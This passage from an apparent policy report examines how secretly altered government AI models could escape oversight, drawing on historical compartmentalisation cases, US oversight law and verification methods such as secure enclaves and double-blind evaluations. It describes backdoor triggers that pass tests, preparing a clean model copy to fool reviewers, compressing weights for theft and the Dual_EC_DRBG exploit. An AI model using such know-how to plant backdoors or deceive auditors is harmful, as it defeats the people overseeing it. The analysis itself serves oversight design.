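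Philbin and Goldsmith did not conclude that the whole programme was illegal. In May 2004 they completed a new opinion that relied mainly on Congress's authorisation of military force after the attacks. The White House maintained throughout that the president had the necessary authority. But the Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate", and concluded that the White House's restrictions had undermined the department's ability to do its job.

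The restrictions also made the programme less useful. Many CIA officials complained that too few working-level staff had access, and FBI agents received leads with little explanation of where they came from. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the information generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

Wider access didn't guarantee that overseers got accurate information. From 2006 the surveillance court supervised the NSA's collection of telephone records. All of its judges knew about the programme and had the right to know how it worked, but they relied on the NSA's description of it. The NSA told them that it had a reasonable, specific suspicion about every number on an automatic "alert list", when it had made no such determination for most of the numbers. The court learned this only in January 2009, when the Justice Department reported it.

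The motive for the secrecy is unclear from the record. Yoo, Addington, Ashcroft and others declined interview requests or didn't respond, and Hayden said nobody had documented the early discussions. The White House may have wanted mainly to keep the programme secret from al-Qaeda. It may also have wanted to avoid lawyers who would object, and a short list of people cleared to know about it would have served both purposes.

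### The cipher company that belonged to the spies

A compartment can conceal tampering with a product for much longer. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold more than 120 countries cipher machines for their diplomatic and military messages. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company in 1970. The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA remained the owner until 2018. Greg Miller of the Washington Post, together with the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF, revealed the full story in February 2020, using the two agencies' internal histories of the operation.

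The NSA helped design the machines' encryption so that the output looked random but American and German codebreakers could read it. The interference began before the purchase, and the NSA designed the internal workings of a model the company released in 1967. Friendly governments could buy secure versions, so a suspicious customer who examined one of those would not have learned whether the machine in its own embassy was secure.

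A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the owners' identities. Within the company, only the chief executive and a few others knew the truth, and most of the staff believed they were selling genuine protection.

Some engineers noticed anyway, because weak encryption leaves traces that a skilled person can find. One of them, Peter Frutiger, had long suspected the company was working with German intelligence. He travelled to Damascus several times to deal with Syrian complaints and apparently fixed the machines' weaknesses without permission. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages, and the company's chief executive fired him.

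The company hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer, the following year, although the NSA worried that she was bright enough to discover the secret. She and a colleague tested the machines' encryption and found it suspiciously weak. She then designed a stronger version, which went into 50 machines before executives found out and stopped it.

The owners needed a better way to deal with such people than firing them, so in 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician, as a scientific adviser. He knew who owned the company, and his reputation helped him persuade engineers and customers that the designs were sound. A secret AI programme could similarly use a respected researcher to assure colleagues that an odd result had an innocent cause.

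Employees who didn't know about the rigging could still suffer for it. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, on suspicion of spying. He spent nine months in prison and couldn't tell his interrogators about the rigging because he didn't know about it. The company paid about $1 million for his release, using money from the BND, and then dismissed him. Bühler began asking questions in public, and some former employees shared their suspicions with journalists. The company denied everything and stayed in business for another quarter of a century.

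In November 2020 the Swiss parliament's Control Delegation, which oversees the intelligence services, published the results of its inquiry. It found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that the company exported weak machines, and had later benefited from this knowledge. The delegation criticised the service for leaving the government largely uninformed for years, but said the government also bore some of the political responsibility. The overseers of a neutral country didn't learn what was happening on its territory, even though officials they supervised knew.

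### A flaw in plain sight

Crypto AG's customers couldn't inspect its designs or check who owned it. Dual_EC_DRBG was a published method for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on, and outsiders soon found its weakness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included the method in a 2006 standard that the NSA helped write.

The method uses an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. This is easy, but working backwards from the result to find the number is practically impossible if the curve is large enough. The standard specified two points, P and Q, without explaining how they were chosen.

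The generator keeps a secret number, s. To produce output, it performs these steps:

1. It multiplies P by s and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as its new secret number, t.
2. It multiplies Q by t, takes the horizontal coordinate of that result, discards 16 bits and releases the rest.
3. It starts again with t in place of s.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. An eavesdropper who has d can take one output and try all 65,536 possible values of its missing 16 bits. One of these gives the point tQ. Multiplying that point by d gives d(tQ) = t(dQ) = tP, and the horizontal coordinate of tP is the generator's next secret number. The eavesdropper can use the next output to confirm the right candidate, then predict everything the generator produces.

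Two cryptographers at the company Certicom had described this possibility in a 2005 patent application. It became widely known in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave a short conference talk about it. They were careful not to accuse anyone. The published design showed that a backdoor could exist, but to prove that someone held d, a researcher would have had to find d, which meant solving the practically impossible problem.

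The method was slow, and many cryptographers distrusted it after 2007, yet NIST left it in the standard. The security company RSA had made it the default in a widely used software toolkit. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, pointed to a deliberate NSA backdoor. NIST then advised against using the method and later removed it from the standard. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made the method the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

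The NSA has never publicly admitted to planting a backdoor. Michael Wertheimer, its former research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the method as soon as researchers pointed out the possible weakness, and called its failure to do so regrettable.

This precedent is relevant to proposals to publish information about secret models. Publication led to a warning within about a year, but not to a fix. Customers relied on the standard, suppliers kept the default setting, and the standards body lacked either the evidence or the will to withdraw the standard.

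A second incident showed that more than one party can exploit such a weakness. In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software for its firewalls, whose users included US government agencies. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own value of Q. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues showed in 2016 that somebody had replaced this value in 2012, which would have let anyone who knew the matching d read protected traffic. Changing this one constant was enough to make that possible, and Juniper took about three years to notice.

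### The secret that Stalin knew before Truman

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-known example of compartmentalization. Its military head, General Leslie Groves, allowed people to know only what they needed for their work, as a general rule. More than 100,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and most of them did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

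Congress knew little more. In 1943 a Senate committee under Harry Truman began asking about the project's huge factories, but Truman dropped the matter when the secretary of war asked him to. Officials briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944, mainly to keep the project funded. Truman received a full briefing only in April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president. By then, Soviet intelligence had been receiving information about the project for years.

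The spies who did the most damage worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, both passed detailed designs to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Codebreakers identified Fuchs that year from intercepted Soviet messages, and he confessed in January 1950.

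Compartments may still be useful against spies despite these failures. Los Alamos was the project's main exception to Groves's rule. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists there be able to discuss one another's work because he thought progress would otherwise be too slow. Fuchs might have learned much less under the rules that applied elsewhere, though the bomb might have taken longer to build.

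Those rules nearly caused a disaster at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers there were storing enriched uranium in ways that risked starting a nuclear chain reaction. They could see everything a reviewer would have needed to see, but nobody had told them what the material was for, so they didn't know that too much of it in one place was dangerous. A visiting scientist from Los Alamos spotted the problem, and Oppenheimer insisted that the workers learn enough to handle the material safely.

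### From exposed secrets to AI models

These four cases can't show how often governments hide something improper from their own overseers, because the successful concealments are missing from the record. Even the known cases took years to become public. Philbin raised his doubts two years before newspapers revealed the surveillance programme, and the public warning about Dual_EC_DRBG came six years before the Snowden documents. More than four decades passed between Frutiger's dismissal and the full exposure of Crypto AG. A lack of public evidence by late 2026 would therefore be only weak evidence that nobody tampered with a government AI model in 2025.

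None of these cases combines both parts of the danger. The people running the surveillance programme kept the state's own lawyers and judges uninformed, but the dispute was about the law, and nobody had rigged a tool that those lawyers and judges depended on. The owners of Crypto AG rigged a product and hid this from the people who made it, but their targets were mostly foreign governments, and the few who knew could believe they were serving their own country. Americans also used Dual_EC_DRBG, but nobody has proved that its weakness was deliberate.

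An official who wanted a model to favour them over their own government's courts or legislature would find it harder to recruit helpers. Several senior officials in 2004 were willing to resign over surveillance aimed at terrorists, and more would presumably object to a plot for one person's benefit. Such objections are a safeguard only if the official needs helpers and the helpers understand what they are working on. The CIA analysts who wrote the early threat assessments were not told what the assessments were for, so they had no reason to object.

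## Who outside a classified AI programme may look inside it?

An insider who understands what is happening still needs somebody to tell. Suppose the engineer who noticed the overnight retraining is a civilian employee of the US Defense Department, and the model belongs to one of its special access programs. She suspects the retraining made the model favour a senior official. Several people outside the programme may lawfully hear this. But Congress had documents and briefings in mind when it wrote the laws that give them access, and none of those laws mentions model weights.

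### The ban on classifying misconduct

The main rules on classification are in *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009 and which still applied in August 2026. Section 1.7 forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Marking the retraining records Top Secret to hide a crime would therefore be improper.

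The words "in order to" make the ban depend on motive. The same records might also reveal how a military system works, which is a legitimate reason for secrecy, and the official who classified them could say it was the only one. The ban also applies only to the classification, so it doesn't stop the underlying conduct or oblige anyone to report it.

Section 1.8 lets people challenge a classification they think is improper only if they already have authorized access to the information. The engineer could challenge the marking on the log entry she saw, but not the compartment's records, because she has never seen them. A member of the public can ask an agency to review a document for release, but must describe it well enough for the agency to find it.

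If her agency rejected the challenge, she could appeal to a panel of senior officials from the departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the national security advisor's staff. An agency head who loses can appeal to the president. According to the ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), the panel decided one appeal over a classification challenge that year. It upheld the NSA's decision to classify the information but told the agency to mark it more precisely. More than 1,200 appeals of all kinds were pending in August 2026, and the ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) attributes over half of them to agencies that missed their own deadlines.

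The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a small body within the National Archives, supervises the classification system. The order gives its director access to special access programs, but an agency head can limit that access to the director and one colleague or, for the most sensitive programs, to the director alone. The office checks whether agencies classify and protect information correctly. In fiscal 2024 it inspected five agencies and found faults in eight of the nine classification guides it examined. But one director with no technical staff could hardly audit a frontier model.

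### What Congress hears

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the secretary of defense may not start a military special access programme until 30 days after notifying the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. It also provides for an annual report with a brief description of each programme, its milestones and its costs. According to an editorial note, the annual reporting duty ended in December 2021, although the text remains in the Code. The note contains nothing about the 30-day rule.

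Congress would not learn about the retraining through either requirement. The programme already exists, so nobody has to announce it again, and one night's training is too small to appear in a summary of costs and milestones.

FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an Air Force instruction under which members of the defence committees have access to all the Defence Department's special access programs except a few "waived" ones. For waived programs, the defence secretary decides that including certain information in a report would harm national security. The secretary then gives that information only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. That is at most 12 people, including those from the two appropriations subcommittees on defence.

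In December 2021 Congress added a broader guarantee in the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*. It bars the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from doing anything that limits the defence committees' access to classified programmes within the committees' jurisdiction. This would help a committee that asked for the retraining records. But Congress left the waiver in place and didn't say what happens if the secretary refuses. A president may also dispute such requirements. FAS reports that when Congress put the 30-day rule into a 2017 spending law, President Trump wrote that he expected to give notice in most cases "as a matter of comity" but reserved the right not to.

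Congress has stronger rights on paper if the model belongs to an intelligence agency. These agencies call their most restricted programmes controlled access programs. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires an agency head to notify Congress before creating one, or even a compartment within one, and bars the agency from spending national intelligence money on it until then. If ALPINE's head worked for a US intelligence agency, he couldn't lawfully hide his extra file in a new compartment without Congress learning that the compartment existed, though the notice wouldn't have to describe the file.

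The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* also lets the intelligence committees demand "any information or material concerning intelligence activities". "Material" could plausibly include a model's weights. But agencies must comply only as far as "due regard" for protecting exceptionally sensitive matters allows, and they make the first judgement about how far that is.

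For covert actions, the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders, the Gang of Eight. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires him to give the other intelligence committee members a general description, and every 180 days he must either give them full access or explain in writing why he won't. These rules would probably never apply to the engineer's case, because a covert action is an attempt to influence conditions abroad without revealing the government's role. The same law forbids covert actions meant to influence American politics. An official who wanted a model to favour him at home would have no reason to notify Congress.

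Lawmakers who do receive a notice may have nobody to help them understand it. Each House member may have only two cleared personal staff, and neither can see the compartmented intelligence that the most sensitive programmes produce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). Committees have their own cleared staff, but the executive branch can ask the House intelligence committee to limit what other members and their staff see. Observers described earlier notices to small groups as oral and often cursory, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). A senator who hears in a ten-minute briefing that a model "received routine updates" is unlikely to ask for the weights from before and after the updates.

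### Inspectors general and the people who can stop them

An inspector general has a staff of auditors and investigators, and the head of the agency normally may not block their inquiries, according to the U.S. Code's *Inspectors General*. But Congress made exceptions for national security, and the Code lets the secretary of defense stop an audit, investigation or subpoena that requires information about operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. Almost any inquiry into a secret military model would require some of this information.

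The inspector general must then report the intervention to Congress, so stopping an inquiry draws attention from outside the department. The energy secretary can likewise withhold restricted nuclear information and intelligence, which matters for the models that the weapons laboratories use. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*, the secretary has seven days to give the inspector general written reasons, and the inspector general then has 30 days to tell Congress. The attorney general has a similar power under the U.S. Code.

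A president can also replace an inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump fired a group of them, including the Defense Department's. Eight sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Storch v. Hegseth*. CBS News reported that a federal judge found he had broken the law by not notifying Congress or giving reasons, but declined to reinstate them. She noted that he could lawfully remove them again after 30 days if he gave Congress notice and reasons. An inquiry into tampering that might benefit the president could therefore lose its leader in about a month.

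Withholding records is a quieter way to obstruct an inspector. *Undoing Accountability*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, lists databases, including a counterintelligence system, to which the Department of Homeland Security has revoked or denied its inspector general's access. The equivalent for an AI model would be to let investigators interview staff but deny them the training logs.

### Auditors and judges

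The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. It has a general right to agency records and can sue for them, but not if the president designates them as relating to foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence, intelligence agencies should cooperate with the GAO, but generally not give it information for audits of their core work, such as collection and analysis. The GAO would probably find it easier to examine a model that plans military supply routes than one that reads intercepted messages.

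Judges can see classified material without a clearance. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, agencies may withhold records from the public on security grounds only if they are "in fact properly classified". This test seems to suit the engineer's case, because a judge in a lawsuit over the retraining records could consider whether section 1.7 forbade the classification. But somebody has to request the records first, and the agency may refuse even to confirm that they exist. Judges also usually defer to an agency's account of the harm that disclosure would do.

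People harmed by the model would have trouble suing because they would have to show that it had affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. Someone whose complaint the model had quietly moved down a list would face the same difficulty. The government can also ask the court to exclude evidence as a state secret, which sometimes ends the case.

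### Whom may the engineer tell?

The inspector general is probably the best choice for an employee who wants to report suspected tampering. Investigators who have been read in to the programme can lawfully hear the classified details. The U.S. Code, alongside its *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General of the Department*, bans punishing employees for such complaints unless they knowingly or recklessly made a false one.

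If she worked for an intelligence agency within the department, such as the NSA, she could use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. She would take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general didn't find it credible, she could go to the committees herself, but she would first have to notify the agency head and follow instructions for contacting them securely. If the agency head had ordered the retraining, the person she suspects would learn of her complaint.

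The executive can also dispute what counts as an urgent concern. In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks, after the Justice Department advised that it didn't meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Lawmakers obtained it only after the inspector general told them it existed.

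As a civilian outside the intelligence agencies, she may have some protection from dismissal if she goes directly to Congress. Federal employment law covers certain disclosures of classified information to Congress, provided that a non-intelligence agency classified the information and the disclosure doesn't reveal intelligence sources or methods. But not every lawmaker is authorised to receive it. She would have to find somebody read in to the programme, and the list of those people may be secret. *Air Force SAP Policy Limits Congressional Contacts* (Aftergood, 2011) reports that Air Force guidance once "strictly" forbade employees to brief Congress on special access programs without authorisation.

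| Person she might tell | Can she share classified details? | Could they examine the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Her supervisor | Yes, if the supervisor is cleared for them | Perhaps, but the supervisor may be involved |
| Defense Department inspector general | Yes, through investigators who are read in | Probably, unless the secretary stops the inquiry |
| Leaders of the defence committees | Yes, through a secure channel | They could ask, but no law expressly gives them the weights |
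| Other members of Congress | Only if they are read in | Very unlikely |
| Government Accountability Office | Only to staff who are read in | Possibly, if the work isn't intelligence |
| Director of the ISOO | Yes, in a complaint about classification | Unlikely, because the office reviews classification |
| A journalist | No | No |

She could go to prison for telling a journalist, even if she was right, because US courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence to leaking classified information.

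The inspector general's investigators could obtain the weights from before and after the retraining, the example answers, and the name of whoever approved the run. They would need specialists to interpret this material, and the programme would have to admit those specialists. If the secretary had ordered the change, he could stop the inquiry, but Congress would then hear that he had intervened. Whether anyone examined the weights after that would depend on how hard the congressional committees pressed him.

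### The 2026 memorandum and the bills in Congress

On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued new rules for AI in military and intelligence work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially change a model "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". This addresses tampering by a supplier or a foreign state. But the memorandum doesn't specify who in the government must know, so an official who orders a change might argue that the government knows and approves of it.

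Other parts of the memorandum would forbid some kinds of tampering. Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and security testing must cover integrity as well as confidentiality. But the memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. When an agency gets an exception to keep working with a company that has repeatedly broken the policy, the agency reports this to two of the president's assistants. One of those assistants and the national cyber director review the testing methods.

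The memorandum's published text gives Congress, inspectors general and the GAO no new right of access. It provides for a classified annex that could contain one, but that wouldn't help outsiders who can't read the annex. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. An order that the White House issued three days before the memorandum requires several departments, all in the executive branch, to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities.

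Congress was considering three major proposals on frontier AI in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act would give the most direct access, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. But each proposal would put its regulator in the Commerce Department, so the evaluators would still work for the president. The proposals also focus on companies that develop frontier models, whereas the engineer retrained a model after the government already had it.

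### An evaluator that answers to Congress

The Foundation for American Innovation objects to this arrangement. In its proposal, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out that the bodies able to test frontier models for the US government are all in the executive branch, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NSA and agencies' own testing teams. These bodies have good reason to look for a loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for one that benefits the officials they work for.

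The executive also has considerable power over AI companies. It awards defence contracts worth up to $200 million each, licenses exports of advanced chips and brings antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues argue that a company might bias its model unasked, to please the people evaluating it. As a precedent, they cite the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court found that officials had probably coerced the companies unconstitutionally. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, an obstacle that someone harmed by a secret model would also face.

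The argument rests on incentives, and nobody has shown that an existing evaluator ignored a model's loyalty to the executive. Officials within the executive branch can also oppose the White House. The lawyers who forced changes to the surveillance programme after 2001 all worked for the president. But they succeeded only after the White House let them see the programme, and an official who controls access could keep such lawyers out.

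The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to create an evaluator in the GAO or in a new body with similar independence. The newsletter version of the proposal also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until lawmakers stopped funding it in 1995. The evaluator would have legal authority to test models built for the government and commercial models that officials use. It would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Until the evaluator exists, independent researchers would audit the commercial models.

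Those audits wouldn't have found the engineer's retraining, because even thorough testing of a model's public version reveals nothing about changes somebody later made to a copy on a classified network. On current evidence, the foundation is also too optimistic in suggesting that a company subject to such tests could truthfully say that nobody can insert a backdoor without detection. Auditors with only a terminal missed Lamerton and Roger's loyal models unless they already knew whom the models served.

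Evaluators in Congress would also increase the number of people who could leak. On the earlier toy figures, ten evaluators, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking, would add about one percentage point to the risk. If foreign spies targeted them and raised each person's chance to 1%, they would add nearly ten points. This added risk is real, but Congress already stores Top Secret documents and employs people cleared to read them. Copying the weights to a new building on Capitol Hill would be more dangerous, but the evaluators could avoid this by working where the model is.

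Finding qualified people could be harder. An evaluator would need researchers who can examine a model's weights and training data, and AI companies pay such people far more than Congress does. NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special pay and hiring rules to attract them, so Congress would also compete with the executive branch. The GAO has a science and technology team, but would need to expand it or borrow specialists from universities. A small permanent staff might be enough if it focused on the few models whose misuse would do the most damage.

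The constitutional objection limits what the evaluator could do with its findings. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that the head of the GAO may not exercise executive power, because Congress can remove him. An evaluator at the GAO could therefore inspect a model and report on it, but probably couldn't forbid the Pentagon to use it. Presidents also claim constitutional control over who sees national security secrets, and in 1988 the Court described their authority in broad terms. Congress would have a stronger legal case if it used its spending power to deny a model funds until the evaluator had examined it. Congress already withholds money from controlled access programs until it is notified of them.

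The foundation itself warns that the access needed to check a model could also be used to shape it, and this includes access by Congress. A committee chair could press the evaluator to demand changes that suit the chair's party. Evaluators should therefore be able to read and test the weights but not alter them, and both parties should receive their reports. Even then, a majority that supports the president might choose not to act on the findings.

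### The British arrangement

Britain has a parliamentary body for secret matters, the Intelligence and Security Committee. Its nine members come from both houses of Parliament, and none may be a minister. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. The Justice and Security Act 2013 requires the intelligence agencies to give the committee what it asks for, unless a minister decides the information is too sensitive. The committee generally needs the prime minister's agreement to examine an ongoing operation, and the prime minister can remove material from its reports.

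If the engineer worked for a British intelligence agency, the committee could ask about the retraining, but a minister could refuse to provide the weights. If that minister was the person the model favoured, the refusal would protect them.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, has the more useful power for this purpose. Under a 2016 law, the commissioner's inspectors can require access to an agency's systems as well as its documents, and a panel of technical experts advises the commissioner. The inspectors might therefore be able to examine a model that an agency used to analyse intercepted messages, but the power wouldn't cover a military model unrelated to surveillance.

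## Can a model be inspected without making it easier to steal?

A programme can let people inspect a model's weights without giving them any means of exporting the file. Unlike a thief, a reviewer doesn't need to take the file out of the building, because she can examine it where it is and leave with only her conclusions. Britain's surveillance inspectors can require access to an agency's systems. If an agency objected that every inspector is one more person who might help a thief, blocking export would be a good answer for the weights.

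### How much could a thief send out?

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, states that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, however they attack. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the only channel out of the inspection room carries one megabyte a day. Sending the weights would take two million days, or about 5,500 years. One megabyte holds roughly 160,000 words, so inspectors could send even a very long audit report on the first day.

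A thief would compress a model's weights before stealing them. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that thieves can compress weights much further than ordinary users do, because they can repair the damage later with extra training. The researchers shrank a 1.5-billion-weight model to a sixteenth of its size with little loss of accuracy, and they estimate that attackers could reach a hundredth.

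| Data leaving each day | Uncompressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte, for an inspection | 5,500 years | 340 years | 55 years |
| 1 gigabyte, for 10,000 people using the model | 5.5 years | 125 days | 20 days |

The bottom row assumes that each user receives 100 kilobytes of answers a day and that a thief could fill all of it with stolen data. That is pessimistic, since users would notice if they got no answers, but the row still suggests that everyday use of a model endangers the weights far more than an inspection does. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that servers that check a model's outputs need much less outgoing bandwidth than the servers that produce them, so an operator could block all outgoing data except the verdict.

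The limit on data leaving the room has to cover every way out. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief can't carry a USB drive out of the building. If a programme doesn't search its visitors, a slow cable won't protect the model.

The limit does little to protect know-how, since an inspector could remember an insight that fits in one paragraph. Allowing only yes-or-no answers would help, because a thousand of them carry at most 125 bytes, or about 20 words, though even that might be very valuable to a rival. A programme can therefore let a fairly wide group of people examine the weights, but it needs to be stricter about who sees the training recipe.

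### Reviewers who take nothing out

On-site review needs no new technology. The programme briefs the reviewers and authorises their access, searches them at the door and gives them computers inside the facility. They can examine the weights saved before and after each round of training, along with the data, code and logs. They write their report there, and only the report leaves the facility, after a security officer has checked it for secrets.

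The SL5 draft already allows for this. Thiergart and colleagues place the study of a model's internal workings inside the weight enclaves and suggest summarising results there before sending them out. The ban on unsigned code would still apply, so reviewers would need to submit their own software well before the visit.

This method suits an investigation better than a fixed test does, because a reviewer can follow up a suspicion. What she can prove depends on her skill, her time and the methods available.

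But the reviewer may not be looking at the right model. A director who expected an inspection could prepare a clean copy of the weights and a matching set of logs. Reviewers can make this harder by choosing, without warning, which server to take the weights from. The director might also use the security check to remove an embarrassing finding from the report. One remedy would be to let the reviewers send a verdict that the security officer cannot change, chosen from a short agreed list such as "nothing found", "problem found" or "access refused".

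### Tests inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is protected hardware in a computer's processors that runs agreed code on data its users cannot copy, and that can prove which code ran. The weight enclaves in the SL5 draft are instead isolated networks inside a building.

The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, so even the computer's administrator sees only scrambled data. The chip also calculates a short number from the software it has loaded and signs it with a key derived from the secret, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. If the software's source code is public, they can also rebuild the program and see whether they get the same short number.

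Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, use an enclave to test a model when the tester mustn't see the weights and the owner mustn't see the questions. The procedure runs as follows:

1. One side starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other advantage.
2. Both sides request an attestation and check that the enclave is running the software they expected.
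3. The owner uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester uploads the questions and the scoring code. Either side may hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both approve.
5. The enclave carries out the test and releases the result to whoever the two sides agreed should have it.

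Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a leading company's private model on August 27, 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, by Isaac, Messing and Lum. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used an old public model and five rows of a public dataset. That trial gave useful feedback but did not protect any real secrets, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the non-profit whose software coordinated both tests.

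Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the 2026 test. Google found it too hard to rewrite all of its private code in a form the other side could check, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly. Google owned the model and ran the data centre, and its own service signed and verified the attestations. These gaps may be tolerable when the worry is that exam questions will leak into a later model's training. They would matter much more if reviewers suspected the owner of tampering, because the tampering could be in the unchecked code.

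An attested test suits a secret programme because the tester doesn't need access to the programme's secrets and the director can't prepare the model for her questions. But the test can still miss a backdoor. If her questions don't include the phrase that ALPINE's head chose, the enclave will produce a genuine, signed pass for a model that has one.

She could do better by running tools inside the enclave that examine the model's internal activity. Nothing in the design rules this out, though the 2026 trial looked only at the model's answers. But both sides would have to approve every revision to a tool, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review slowed them more than the computing did.

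### What does an enclave cost at full scale?

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%. Other measurements vary with the chip, the model and the software. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report a 1–3% loss of speed when running a model and a 10–13% loss when training one on eight chips. Badly configured software raised the loss to 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

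Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss of speed from confidential computing on the older H100 chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a loss of 11.5–20.2% on the same chip under heavy use. Even at 20%, a ten-hour test would take only twelve and a half hours.

The size of the model is a bigger obstacle. The Gemini trial used one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model would need at least 25 of them working together. The eight newer chips in Asad and Grunseid's machine have about 1.5 terabytes in total, which still isn't enough. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure enclaves that span several machines, and Trask and colleagues name such clusters as their next step. There has not yet been a public double-blind test of a model that large.

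### Is this the model they reviewed?

A secure checksum, also called a fingerprint or hash, is often 256 bits long, or 64 characters when written out. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same checksum. It reveals almost nothing about what the weights contain, so it can safely leave the building.

Even if reviewers keep the approved hash out of the programme's reach, somebody has to calculate the deployed model's hash to compare with it, and a server running an altered model could report the approved hash instead.

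*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes running the test in a secure enclave, which then publishes a signed record linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. A separate enclave runs the deployed model and loads only weights that match the record. It can also attach an attestation to each answer, so an analyst could confirm that the answer came from the reviewed model.

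Their prototype ran a small Llama model inside an enclave at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. Most of the slowdown came from using general-purpose processors, which ran the model at only 2.04 tokens a second without the enclave.

A matching hash proves that two copies of a model are identical, but not that they are free of tampering, so ALPINE's altered weights would still pass. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) makes the same point about software, describing an enclave's measurement as "identity, not behavior". The hash also covers only the files included in it. An operator could leave the main weights alone and change the model's standing instructions, so reviewers need to hash everything that affects the answers.

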